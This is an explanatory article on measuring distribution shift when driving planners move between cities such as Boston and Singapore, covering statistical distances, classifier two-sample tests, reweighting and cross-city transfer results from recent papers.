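# Measuring distribution shift when self-driving cars and robots move to new places, and what it shows about generalisation

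## What changes when a driving system moves to a new city?

A self-driving car's software turns readings from its cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. In many current systems, part of that software is a policy, a learned function from observations to actions. Engineers often create the policy by imitation learning, which means recording human drivers and training the policy to choose what the human chose in the same situation. The recordings come from particular streets, and another city has different junctions, different drivers and sometimes different laws. A distribution is the whole range of situations together with how often each one occurs, and distribution shift is the difference between the distribution a system was trained or tested on and the one it now meets.

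Operators have mostly expanded one city at a time. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to differences in road geometry, traffic rules and how road users interact. The usual remedy is to record human driving in the new city and train the policy further on those recordings, which is slow and expensive.

Whether a company could skip that step depends on how different the two places are and how much worse a particular system does in the second. The places may differ in their streets, traffic and images, and researchers can measure these differences in several ways. They exist whether or not a robot ever drives there, but the drop in performance also depends on the system. Unfamiliar trees may change every camera image without affecting the driving, while a different rule about which side of the road to use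 can make the system fail on a street that looks much the same.

### Boston and Singapore

Boston and Singapore are a convenient pair to compare because two public datasets cover both cities. The older one, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), used two Renault Zoe cars with identical sensor layouts to record driving in two districts of Boston and three of Singapore. Differences between the two cities' recordings therefore come mostly from the place rather than the equipment.

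A new city looks different, with different vegetation, buildings and road markings. The road layout also differs, in how lanes connect and how junctions are built. The traffic mix, meaning the types and numbers of vehicles and other road users, can differ greatly even between identical junctions.

Driving habits also differ between cities, though they are harder to see in a photograph. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, a later dataset that adds Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, mention that Boston drivers love to double park. Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024) measured driving habits in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*. They simulated the surrounding traffic with a standard car-following formula that has five adjustable values, and searched for the values that best reproduced the recorded positions in each city. The best-fitting minimum gap to the car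 in front was 1.0 for Boston and 2.5 for Singapore, and the best-fitting maximum deceleration was 3.5 for Boston and 1.0 for Singapore. These figures are coarse because they come from a grid of candidate values, and a short gap may be due as much to dense, slow traffic as to drivers' temperament. Behaviour also varies within a city. A Boston driver may follow closely downtown and leave more room on the highway. When Vasudevan and colleagues fitted each recording separately and grouped the results, 16 groups worked best, even though the recordings came from only four cities.

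Traffic rules also change between cities. Drivers keep left in Singapore, under the Keep-Left Rule in the Singapore Police Force's official handbook, *Basic Theory of Driving*, and keep right in Boston. Traffic therefore circulates in opposite directions at the two cities' roundabouts. Massachusetts law requires drivers entering a roundabout to yield to vehicles already in it. Those vehicles come from the left in Boston, whereas circulating traffic in Singapore comes from the right.

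### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians classify these changes by whether the correct response to a given observation also changes. If x is what the policy observes and y is the correct response, covariate shift changes p(x), the frequency of each observation, but leaves p(y|x), the correct response given the observation, the same. More roundabouts, denser crowds and tropical trees are covariate shifts, since a driver should still stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a palm. Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes.

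Turning at a red light is a clean example of concept shift. WUPE's *Here's When You Can Legally Turn Left On A Red Light* quotes state guidance that allows Massachusetts drivers to turn right on red after a full stop unless a sign forbids it. The Language Councils' *Left Turn on Red*, an entry in a database of local Mandarin vocabulary, describes Singapore's equivalent, a left turn on red at T-junctions. A right turn in Singapore crosses the oncoming lanes. So a policy that observes a red light, an empty junction and a route leading right should stop and then go in Boston but wait in Singapore.

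Whether the change counts as covariate shift, though, depends on what x contains. If the policy also receives a map with the direction of every lane, or just the name of the city, the two observations differ and one function could give the right answer in both places. The change is then covariate shift into a region where a Boston-trained policy has no examples. That policy will probably still make the wrong turn, but more examples can fix the problem. If the observation leaves out which city the car is in, examples from Singapore will contradict those from Boston, and no single policy can satisfy both.

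A developer who assumes covariate shift takes a risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes the assumption as very strong and untestable, because checking it would require correct responses from the new place, which the developer lacks.

AI safety researchers began studying distribution shift because a system outside its training conditions can perform badly while still reporting high confidence, so it fails without warning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that learned safety checks can fail the same way. Research has continued, and a 2025 survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, matches specific causes of shift with specific safety problems.

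### A worked example with two kinds of junction

A hypothetical driving system handles 99% of signalled junctions and 80% of roundabouts correctly. In city A, 90% of junctions have signals and 10% are roundabouts. In city B, the split is even.

| | Share of roundabouts | Success at signals | Success at roundabouts | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 10% | 99% | 80% | 97.1% |
| City B, same skill | 50% | 99% | 80% | 89.5% |
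| City B, worse at roundabouts | 50% | 99% | 60% | 79.5% |

Each overall figure is an average weighted by the mix of junctions. For city A it is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 80 = 97.1. If the system moves to B and performs just as well at each type of junction, the overall figure still falls by 7.6 points, because it meets roundabouts, where it does worse, five times as often. If it also gets worse at roundabouts, with success there falling from 80% to 60%, the overall figure drops by another 0.5 × 20 = 10 points.

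Engineers can try to reduce the 7.6-point loss by training the system on roundabouts in city A. To reduce the other 10 points, they need to find out what is different about the roundabouts in city B.

The split depends on the order in which the changes are made, so analysts have to say which order they used. If the order is reversed, so that roundabout success falls first while A's mix stays the same, the fall in skill accounts for only 2 points of the loss and the change in mix accounts for 15.6. The total is 17.6 either way.

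How much of the loss is attributed to a change of mix also depends on how finely situations are categorised. Suppose every roundabout in A has one lane, half of those in B have two, and the system handles 80% of single-lane roundabouts and 40% of two-lane ones. Its success rate at roundabouts in B is then 60%, as in the table, even though it is no worse at either size. Categorising roundabouts by size would attribute the whole loss to the change of mix. But if traffic in B circulates the other way, no finer sorting by size will explain the loss, because the correct manoeuvre has changed.

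An operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is approved to drive in, such as certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. It doesn't specify how often each condition occurs, so A and B could both lie within one approved domain and success would still fall by 17.6 points. Researchers often use "domain" more loosely. *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) treats each of its four training areas, which include two university campuses and a test site, as a separate domain.

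A dataset also may not have the same mix of conditions as the city it came from. Caesar and colleagues picked the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes by hand because they were interesting, including some with construction sites, jaywalkers and rare vehicles. Night scenes make up 11.6% of the annotated frames in nuScenes, while nuPlan leaves out night and heavy rain. A system could therefore face a distribution shift when it moves from the Boston data in one dataset to the Boston data in the other.

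### How researchers test a move

Much of the research concerns end-to-end planners, in which a single network turns input from cameras or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a planned path. The older modular design uses separate parts to detect objects, predict their movements and plan, with results passed between them. The first part of an end-to-end planner condenses the scene into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and the rest of the network plans from that. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this shared representation makes the planner especially sensitive to a move, because if it encodes features peculiar to the training city, the whole plan depends on them.

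Researchers test how well a driving system generalises to a new city by zero-shot transfer, which means running the trained system there without further training. The cities used for training and evaluation must be kept strictly separate. More commonly, researchers train and evaluate on data that mix several cities, so a good score shows only that the planner works in places covered by its training data.

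The generalisation gap is the difference between performance under training conditions and performance under new ones. Researchers report it as a subtraction or as a ratio, and the choice affects how large it seems. In the junction example, success falls by 17.6 points, while the failure rate rises sevenfold, from 2.9% to 20.5%. Naeinian and colleagues use a ratio of errors, which was nearly ten for one planner moved from Boston to Singapore.

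Both versions compare the system's performance in the new city with its performance at home, so they also count any extra difficulty of the new city. If a system trained in B reached only 85% there, the transferred system, at 79.5%, would be just 5.5 points behind it. A transfer matrix gives performance for every pairing of training city and test city, so readers can compare a system both with its own performance at home and with that of a locally trained system.

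How performance is measured depends on the type of test. In open-loop evaluation, the planner proposes a path at each moment of a recording, and the evaluator measures how far it is from the path the human driver took. The car then continues along the human's path, whatever the planner proposed. In closed-loop evaluation, a controller uses the proposed path to drive the car, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up.

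Open-loop tests are easy to run, but they can mislead. In introducing nuPlan, Caesar and colleagues describe a merge where going now and going later are equally sound, but a distance measure penalises whichever one the human did not choose. Li and colleagues found a worse problem. They measured how far a planned path strays sideways from the line of the starting lane, and two of the methods compared scored well by producing paths that barely moved or that ignored the scene. When they trained their own planner further on three nuPlan cities, its sideways error fell in each city held back for testing, but its closed-loop driving got worse.

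Closed-loop simulation also has limitations. If the other cars only repeat their recorded movements, they may drive into the simulated car when it is not where the original car was. nuPlan can make them react, using the same car-following formula that Vasudevan and colleagues fitted, but *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) still replays pedestrians and cyclists from the recording because their behaviour is hard to model. The original nuPlan design also did not redraw the camera image from the car's new position, so planners working from raw sensor data could enter only the open-loop task. Its closed-loop scores therefore do not show how well a planner handles the difference in appearance between Boston and Singapore.

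### Errors that lead to more errors

Open-loop tests miss compounding error, which can occur in closed-loop driving when one mistake makes another more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this happens. Standard learning theory assumes that test cases don't depend on the learner's answers, but each action a driving policy takes affects what it observes next. A car that steers slightly too far left ends up in a position that the human drivers in its training data rarely occupied, so it has few examples to go on and is more likely to err again.

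*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier bound on how errors accumulate. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the human expert visits, and runs for T steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. But one error may take the car into a situation no recording covers, where there is no guarantee that its later choices will be right, so a single error can lead to as many as T mistakes. Since the car has T opportunities to make that first error, the expected total can reach T²ε.

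Wang and colleagues use nine-second scenarios with ten decisions a second, so the number of decisions, T, is 90. With an error rate, ε, of one in a thousand, Tε is 0.09 mistakes and T²ε is 8.1. If the move to a new city doubles the error rate, the extra errors counted one at a time come to 0.09 per scenario. In the worst case for closed-loop driving they come to 8.1, because one mistake caused by the new city can make the policy drift off course and make more mistakes.

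That is an upper limit, which some problems reach but many do not. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss grows only in proportion to T if the error rate is low in the situations the policy itself reaches and no single error adds much loss. Drifting 20 centimetres and steering back adds little, while entering a Singapore roundabout in the Boston direction adds a great deal.

DAgger aims for a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The learner drives, an expert says what to do in each situation, those answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. The method was tested on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) re-examines how imitation errors depend on the length of the task and derives new guarantees for a variant of DAgger. Driving researchers often add artificially disturbed examples to the recordings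 instead, which is easier. Caesar and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet, a driving network whose developers found plain imitation insufficient even with 30 million examples and added such disturbances.

Karnchanachari and colleagues report that this drift is called "covariate shift". The term fits the formal definition, since the observations change but the right response to each does not. It is confusing, though, because the policy causes the change, which also happens on the streets where the training data came from. Two planners with the same open-loop error in Singapore can therefore get very different closed-loop scores there if only one of them recovers from a mistake within a few steps.

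## Can the difference between two places be expressed as a number?

Boston and Singapore differ in many ways, and there is no obvious way to combine those differences into a single number. To get one, researchers have to describe all the driving in both cities in a common form and then choose a method for comparing the two sets of descriptions. Statistical methods for the comparison are well understood, but the choice of description is more arbitrary and can change the result a lot.

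### Why driving logs need condensing

A driving log typically records the position, heading, speed and size of each road user near the car over time, along with the car's own motion and the shape of the road. Logs differ in length and in the number of road users, and no two match exactly. Two cities therefore can't be compared by counting how often each exact situation occurs, because every situation would occur only once. Logs from the same street on two different days would overlap as little as logs from Boston and Singapore.

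To compare two places, researchers reduce each log to a fixed-length list of numbers. They can choose the measurements by hand, such as average speed or the distance to the nearest car, but the comparison then misses anything they left out. They can instead use an encoder, a neural network trained to give similar situations similar numbers. Each log becomes a point, each city becomes a cloud of points, and researchers can measure how much the clouds overlap.

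For camera data, comparing pixels directly takes less computation. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, did this with images from a driving simulator. One of their measures, histogram intersection, counts how many pixels each image has at each brightness level in red, green and blue, and adds up the overlap. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical histograms. Two frames from the same simulated road scored 0.83. Raising the pixel values by 40, on a scale from 0 to 255, lowered the score to 0.63, and raising them by 120 lowered it to 0.11. Sikar and Garcez also computed Bhattacharyya distance and relative entropy from the same histograms.

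All of these measures detect a change in lighting, but they don't depend on where the pixels are in the image. A mirror image of a Boston street has the same histogram as the original, even though the traffic is now on the left. A cloud passing over the sun would therefore register as a larger shift than traffic moving to the other side of the road.

### Total variation, Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy

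Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no outcomes. In the earlier example with two kinds of junction, roundabouts made up 10% of the junctions in city A and 50% of those in city B. If the description includes only the type of junction, the total variation distance between the cities is 0.4.

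Total variation ignores how far apart two situations are. Suppose every driver in one city leaves 10 metres to the car in front, and every driver in another leaves 11. The event "a gap under 10.5 metres" has probability 1 in the first city and 0 in the second, so the total variation is 1. It would still be 1 if drivers in the second city left 50 metres.

Wasserstein distance does distinguish these cases. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. In the example, the distances are 1 metre and 40 metres. To use this measure, somebody has to define the distance between two situations, which is easy for gaps in metres and much harder for a roundabout and a motorway merge.

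Maximum mean discrepancy compares two samples using a smooth function that separates them. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008) explains that the function should be large on points from one sample and as negative as possible on points from the other, and that the statistic is the difference between the function's averages on the two samples. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) formally define the discrepancy as the largest difference in expected value over the functions in the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The researcher chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar two points are, and the kernel determines which functions count as smooth. The family of functions must be rich enough to detect any difference, but restricted enough that estimates from finite samples converge quickly.

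Each of these three distances is the largest possible gap between a function's average in one place and its average in the other. They differ in which functions they allow. Total variation allows any function with values between 0 and 1. The standard Wasserstein distance allows functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, and maximum mean discrepancy allows functions that are smooth as measured by its kernel.

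### Using a classifier to measure the difference

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, object that kernel methods require a hand-designed representation and return values in units that are hard to interpret. They recommend training a classifier instead, an idea they trace back to 2003. For two cities, the test works like this:

1. Collect equal numbers of situations from both cities and label each one with its city.
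2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the city from the situation.
4. Run the classifier on the held-out situations and record how often it is right.
5. Compare this accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the two cities have the same distribution, the labels can't be predicted from the situations, so the accuracy should stay near 50%. It must be measured on held-out data, because a large network can memorise the labels of its training examples and score close to 100% on them even when the distributions are identical.

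Even if the cities are identical, the accuracy will usually differ a little from 50% by chance. The number of correct answers on n held-out situations then behaves like the number of heads in n coin flips, so the accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 4,000 situations that is about 0.8 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% would be very unlikely by chance. Holding out more situations reduces this noise but leaves fewer for training, which matters most when the difference is subtle.

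The accuracy also converts directly into total variation. Let P(S) be the share of the first city's situations that fall in some set S, and Q(S) the share of the second city's. Any classifier amounts to a choice of S, since it answers "first city" for situations inside S and "second city" for those outside. With equal numbers from each city,

accuracy = ½ P(S) + ½ (1 − Q(S)) = ½ + ½ (P(S) − Q(S)).

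The best possible classifier uses the set for which P(S) − Q(S) is largest, and this largest value is the total variation distance. So the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ × total variation, which rearranges to

total variation = 2 × (best possible accuracy − ½).

In the junction example, the best rule is to answer "city A" at signals and "city B" at roundabouts. This is right for 90% of A's junctions and 50% of B's, an average of 70%. The result is 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4, as before.

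A real classifier gives only a lower bound, because the set it has learned may not be the best one. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the shortfall is exactly twice the classifier's excess error over the best possible classifier. If the best accuracy is 70% and a trained network reaches 66%, the estimate is 0.32 instead of 0.4. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives a lower bound that adds the accuracies within the two groups and subtracts 1, so accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 give a bound of 0.4. This bound holds for the classifier's true accuracy, so an analyst working from a finite test set also has to subtract a margin for sampling error.

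The encoder can also hide differences, because it may give the same list of numbers to two situations that differ in the logs. No classifier working from those lists can then tell the two situations apart. Any difference between the lists must already have been present in the logs, so the total variation between two sets of representations is never larger than the total variation between the logs.

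### Weeks and regions in one company's road tests

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to real driving. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, wanted to compare software versions fairly. If DiDi tests one version this week and another next week, the second may score better only because traffic was easier.

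The main dataset has about 177,000 recorded segments, each 10 to 15 seconds long, in which another road user cuts in on the test car. The encoder takes the motion of the car and of up to 128 other road users over 15 time steps, along with features of the road. One part of the network relates the car to the surrounding traffic, and another relates it to the road. The encoder then condenses the whole sequence into 64 numbers. A second network is trained alongside the encoder to reconstruct the movements from those numbers and to predict quantities such as the time to collision, which pushes the encoder to keep information about behaviour. The encoder receives no camera images, so the representation leaves out how the streets look.

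To test whether the representation captures something meaningful, Lu and colleagues sorted the cut-ins into 27 clusters. They then compared how two sets of events were distributed across the clusters: one month of events flagged by automatic rules and a year of problems reported by human operators. The correlation between the two distributions was 0.758. This is decent evidence that the clusters correspond to recurring kinds of trouble on the road, though it doesn't show that the encoder keeps all the information that matters.

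They trained the encoder on a month of data from several software versions, but every comparison used recordings from a single version. This control is necessary because the car's own motion is part of each scenario. A version that brakes earlier would produce different scenarios on the same streets.

The classifier identified the correct week 53.3% of the time when the data came from two weeks in the same region, and the correct region 66.5% of the time when the data came from two regions in the same week. The formula converts these accuracies into total variation estimates of 0.067 and 0.330. The regional estimate means that some set of cut-in situations is about 33 percentage points more common in one region than in the other. It is based only on cut-ins, so the distance between the two regions for all driving could be different.

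Lu and colleagues repeated the test with different classifiers and training settings, and averaged the accuracy within each group of runs:

| What they varied | Accuracy between weeks | Accuracy between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Type of classifier | 54.9% | 65.8% |
| Ratio of the two groups in training | 57.7% | 70.9% |
| Number of training examples | 52.6% | 64.1% |
| Size and regularisation of the classifier | 54.9% | 67.1% |

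The regions were easier to tell apart than the weeks in every group, so the ordering seems reliable. The number is less stable. The regional averages correspond to total variation estimates between 0.28 and 0.42, and the weekly ones to estimates between 0.05 and 0.15. Some variation is expected because these estimates are lower bounds, and a weaker classifier or one with less data detects less of the difference.

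### Finding out what changed

The figure of 0.067 doesn't show what was different about the second week, so Lu and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities for individual scenarios to find out. For each scenario, they take its nearest neighbours in the 64-number representation and average the classifier's probability that they came from the second week. The average should be close to one half where the two weeks match. They also count how many of the neighbours actually came from the second week and test whether the count could be due to chance, correcting for the number of tests. Then they rank the remaining neighbourhoods by how lopsided they are and drop those that largely duplicate a higher-ranked one.

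These neighbourhoods had recognisable causes. U-turns were more frequent in the second period because the test routes had changed. Cut-ins by large vehicles were more frequent in the first because temporary road works made the test car slow down, and other vehicles then cut in ahead of it. The U-turns show that the number can reflect a change in where the company sent its cars rather than a change in the city.

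All of these differences are between weeks. Lu and colleagues search for local differences only when the classifier's advantage over chance, after allowing for sampling error, is between 0.01 and 0.1 (accuracies of roughly 51% to 60%). They found that above the upper limit nearly every neighbourhood is lopsided, so the search doesn't single out any of them. The advantage between regions was 0.150 to 0.165, well over the limit, so the method reports only a global difference. An engineer who wants to know how two regions differ would need another technique.

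The appendix compares the shift between weeks with the change in an outcome that DiDi cares about, the share of scenarios in which a discomfort score passes a set threshold. The total variation estimate was about 0.068, but the share differed by only 0.0016, at 6.24% in one period and 6.08% in the other.

The two figures can be so far apart because a change in the mix of situations affects overall performance only if the system does better in some situations than in others. In the junction example, a shift of 0.4 lowered performance by 7.6 points, but it would have had no effect if the system did equally well at both kinds of junction. As long as the event rate in each kind of situation stays the same, total variation is an upper limit on how far a change of mix can move the overall rate, but the actual change can be anywhere below that limit.

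### Correcting a test result for a different mix

Importance weighting uses the measured difference to estimate how a system would score under a different mix of situations. Each test case is weighted by how common its kind of situation is in the target place, divided by how common it is in the test place. In the junction example, a roundabout test from city A gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a signal test gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted average is 89.5%, which is exactly the score in city B if the system is as skilled at each junction type there as in city A.

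The calculation relies on two assumptions:

- **Overlap.** Every kind of situation in the target place must also occur in the test data. No weight can make up for a situation with zero examples, and a set of Boston recordings contains no roundabouts with clockwise traffic.
- **An unchanged metric given the representation.** Situations with the same representation must have the same expected score in both places. In the version of the example where the system succeeds at only 60% of city B's roundabouts, weighting still gives 89.5%, while the true figure is 79.5%.

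Whether the second assumption holds depends on the encoder as well as on the world. DiDi's encoder receives positions, speeds and road features. If rain made braking harsher in cut-ins where these inputs were the same, the weights could not account for the higher discomfort rate in a wet week.

Lu and colleagues reweight only the scenarios in neighbourhoods where they found a difference, cap those weights, and give all other scenarios a weight of 1. They first tried this on artificial data where they knew the answer. The source distribution P was a mixture of two bell curves. The target Q was 90% P, with the remaining 10% concentrated in a narrow bump around 2. The metric was the share of values above 1.5, so the whole bump counted towards it. The true share under Q was 0.4097, and the uncorrected estimate from P was 0.3466. Weighting raised the estimate to 0.3915, removing 71.2% of the error.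 The remaining error can come from missing part of the affected region, estimating the weights imprecisely or capping them.

Weighting also makes an estimate noisier, because a few cases can count for a lot. If 100 of a company's 1,000 junction tests in city A were at roundabouts, those 100 would determine half of the estimate for city B. Lu and colleagues prove that, with perfectly known weights and a large sample, weighting reduces the expected squared error if it removes more squared bias than it adds variance. When the shift and the sample are both small, the unweighted estimate can be better.

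On real cut-in data, corrected estimates based on one period were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the actual discomfort rates in two later periods. A second test used a broader dataset with 13 categories of scenario and about 90,000 scenarios a day. The event rate rose from 0.011001 on the first day to 0.011485 on the second and 0.011764 on the third. Using the first day's rate unchanged for the later days gave relative errors of 4.21% and 6.49%, and weighting reduced these to 0.63% and 0.97%.

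The daily result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agreement to within 1% may be partly luck. With 90,000 independent scenarios and an event rate of about 1.1%, chance alone would typically make two days with the same underlying rate differ by about 0.0005, which is as much as the first two days differed.

All of these corrections were across weeks or days. A company entering a new city would want a correction across regions, but Lu and colleagues did not show one, and the regional shift is too large for their local method. The weights also require scenarios recorded in the target place with the same software, so the company must already have driven there. The work was motivated by the need to compare two software versions, but the representation includes the car's own motion, so a change in how the software drives could register as a change in the traffic. The weights might then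 remove some of the difference the company wants to measure.

### How the answer depends on the representation

Lu and colleagues also tried representations of 10 and 128 numbers, and a 64-number version trained with an extra constraint that keeps the numbers closer to a standard bell curve. Overall accuracy stayed between about 54% and 56%, but the local findings changed completely. With 10 numbers, the method found scattered neighbourhoods that barely overlapped with the original ones. With 128 numbers, or with the extra constraint, it found none.

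They conclude that 64 numbers is the best compromise. But they scored the other versions by their overlap with the neighbourhoods found by the 64-number model, which gives that model a perfect score by definition. The ablation therefore gives little reason to trust one size over another. The U-turns and road works are still convincing because people looked at the scenarios and recognised them.

Research on ordinary photographs shows how much the representation can matter. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three huge collections of web images a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Liu and He argue that the network had learned something about what the pictures show, because its features were also useful for recognising objects. As a control, they split one collection at random into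 pretend datasets, and a network trained to tell these apart found no pattern that carried over to new images.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, give a less flattering explanation. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to one format leaves faint traces that networks can use to tell the collections apart. To isolate those traces, they shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences identified the correct collection 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the images themselves. Saleknia and Sabokrou also tested networks trained on the real images with meaningless 100-by-100-pixel textures. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to the collection in which that size is most common.

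Saleknia and Sabokrou then compared the same three collections in three ways, using one pretrained image encoder. Retraining the encoder's final stage gave 85.7% accuracy. A simple linear classifier on its unchanged output gave 66.9%. Sorting the images into three clusters without labels, then matching clusters to collections as well as possible, gave 47.0%. They take the last figure as the best measure of how much the content differs. It may well be too low, because clustering groups images by whatever varies most among them, and a real difference between collections can be too small to determine the clusters. The experiments do show convincingly that high accuracy can come from differences that don't matter. Liu and He's control doesn't rule this out, because its pretend datasets were random parts of one collection and so all had the same mix of image sizes.

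Driving datasets are open to the same problem. *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2020) trained a network to tell five lane-detection datasets apart, using 6,000 images from each. After half the images in two of the datasets were replaced with simulated ones restyled to look real, the network separated the datasets less well because the images had become more alike, even though the roads had not changed.

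A classifier that separates Boston from Singapore could likewise rely on the camera or the image compression instead of the streets. The nuScenes dataset reduces this risk by using identical cars in both cities. DiDi's encoder avoids image traces by taking tracked movements as input, but a classifier that uses road features might still learn to recognise particular junctions. Those junctions would be a real difference between the regions, but they might not affect how a car should drive.

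### A small p-value does not mean a large shift

Two-sample tests usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two distributions were the same. The p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. With a million held-out situations, a classifier accuracy of 50.2% is four standard deviations from chance and has a p-value of about 0.00003, but corresponds to a total variation of only 0.004. Operators of large fleets will therefore find a statistically significant difference between almost any two weeks.

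The artificial data from Lu and colleagues contains a more extreme case. Nine tenths of Q is a copy of P, so the total variation between them is at most 0.1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, an older test for one-dimensional data, still gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁶. The classifier reached 53.1% accuracy, which gives a total variation estimate of 0.062. This is below the true value, as a lower bound usually is.

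P-values can also fail to separate a small shift from a large one. For the classifier, Lu and colleagues calculated p-values by shuffling the labels up to 80 times and counting how often the classifier did as well with shuffled labels as with the real ones. The smallest p-value this can produce is 1/81, or about 0.012. They got this value for both the narrow bump and a third dataset with a completely different shape, on which the classifier's accuracy was 64.9%.

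## How much worse do driving models do in a city they were not trained on?

A driving model can lose much more performance when it moves from one city to another than when it moves the other way. In one set of experiments, a planner's path error rose almost tenfold when it moved from Boston to Singapore, while the same design trained in Singapore did only 28% worse in Boston. A distance that is the same in both directions, like those in the previous section, could not have predicted both results, so researchers have to train a system in one city and run it in the other to measure the loss.

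### Keeping the test city out of the training data

In March 2026, Naeinian and colleagues split the nuScenes recordings by city and trained each planner on either Boston or Singapore. They then tested each planner on other recordings from the same city and, without further training, on recordings from the other city. The datasets are small, with 2.12 hours of training data and 0.42 hours of test data for Boston, and 1.68 and 0.40 hours for Singapore.

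In the usual nuScenes test, models are trained and tested on data from both Boston and Singapore. A planner with a standard supervised design has an average path error of 0.69 m on that test. The same design has an error of 0.60 m when trained and tested in Boston, 0.87 m when trained and tested in Singapore, and 5.86 m when trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. The usual test does not measure this last error because its training data includes both cities.

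Mixed scores don't show which planners will do well in a new city either. Two of the other planners had almost identical errors on the mixed test, 0.61 m and 0.63 m. When Naeinian and colleagues trained them on Boston alone and tested them in Singapore, their errors were 0.95 m and 3.93 m.

### From Boston to Singapore and back

The planner in these tests is LAW, which uses camera images to plan the car's path for the next three seconds. During training it also learns to predict how its own representation of the scene will change. The tests use two open-loop measures. Path error is the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's actual positions, and the collision rate is the percentage of planned paths that would have hit something.

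The part of the network that turns images into a representation is called the backbone. LAW normally uses a Swin Transformer, which has first learned to classify labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. With that backbone, the results were:

| Trained in | Tested in | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
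| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |

The Boston planner's error one second ahead is already 3.55 m in Singapore, compared with 0.28 m in Boston. The planner probably also misjudged how fast the car would be going. Driving on the wrong side of the road can't easily explain such a large error, because a car doesn't cross a lane in one second.

The collision rates are based on few events. At two samples a second, 0.42 hours of test driving gives about 3,000 samples, so the Boston planner's home rate of 0.32% is around ten collisions, compared with nearly 180 in Singapore. That increase is far too large to be chance, but the ratio of 19.3 between the two rates would change a lot with a few more or fewer collisions in Boston.

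Naeinian and colleagues revised the paper in June 2026. The new abstract still calls the supervised planner's loss severe, but it gives no ratios and makes narrower claims for the alternatives to supervised backbones. All the figures here come from the March version.

### Which error to divide by

Naeinian and colleagues divide a planner's error in the new city by its error in the city where it was trained. The ratio is 9.8 for the Boston planner (5.86/0.60) and 1.28 for the Singapore planner (1.11/0.87).

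A company deciding whether to collect data in Singapore would instead want to compare two planners there. The one trained elsewhere has an error of 5.86 m and the one trained in Singapore has an error of 0.87 m, a ratio of 6.7. For a planner moved out of Singapore, the same comparison is 1.11 m against 0.60 m, a ratio of 1.85.

| Move | Path error compared with home | Path error compared with a local planner | Collisions compared with home | Collisions compared with a local planner |
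|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 9.8 | 6.7 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Singapore to Boston | 1.28 | 1.85 | 1.07 | 1.94 |

The two comparisons differ because the planner trained in Singapore does worse in Singapore than the planner trained in Boston does in Boston. Singapore's streets may be harder to plan for, and the Singapore planner had less training data. Comparing each planner's performance in the new city with its performance at home therefore makes the Boston planner's loss look larger and the Singapore planner's look smaller.

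The choice of baseline also changes how asymmetric the results look. When each planner is compared with its own performance at home, the Boston planner's ratio is 7.6 times the Singapore planner's. When each is compared with a local planner instead, the Boston ratio is 3.6 times as large, so about half of the asymmetry comes from the baseline.

The rest is harder to explain. Naeinian and colleagues point to the side of the road cars drive on, but that changes in both directions, so it can't by itself make one move so much worse than the other. Two of the 19 backbones in their table also have a larger path-error ratio when moving from Singapore to Boston, although the paper describes Boston to Singapore as consistently the harder direction. One of the two has a ratio of 7.7 towards Boston and 6.1 towards Singapore.

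### Low ratios and bad planners

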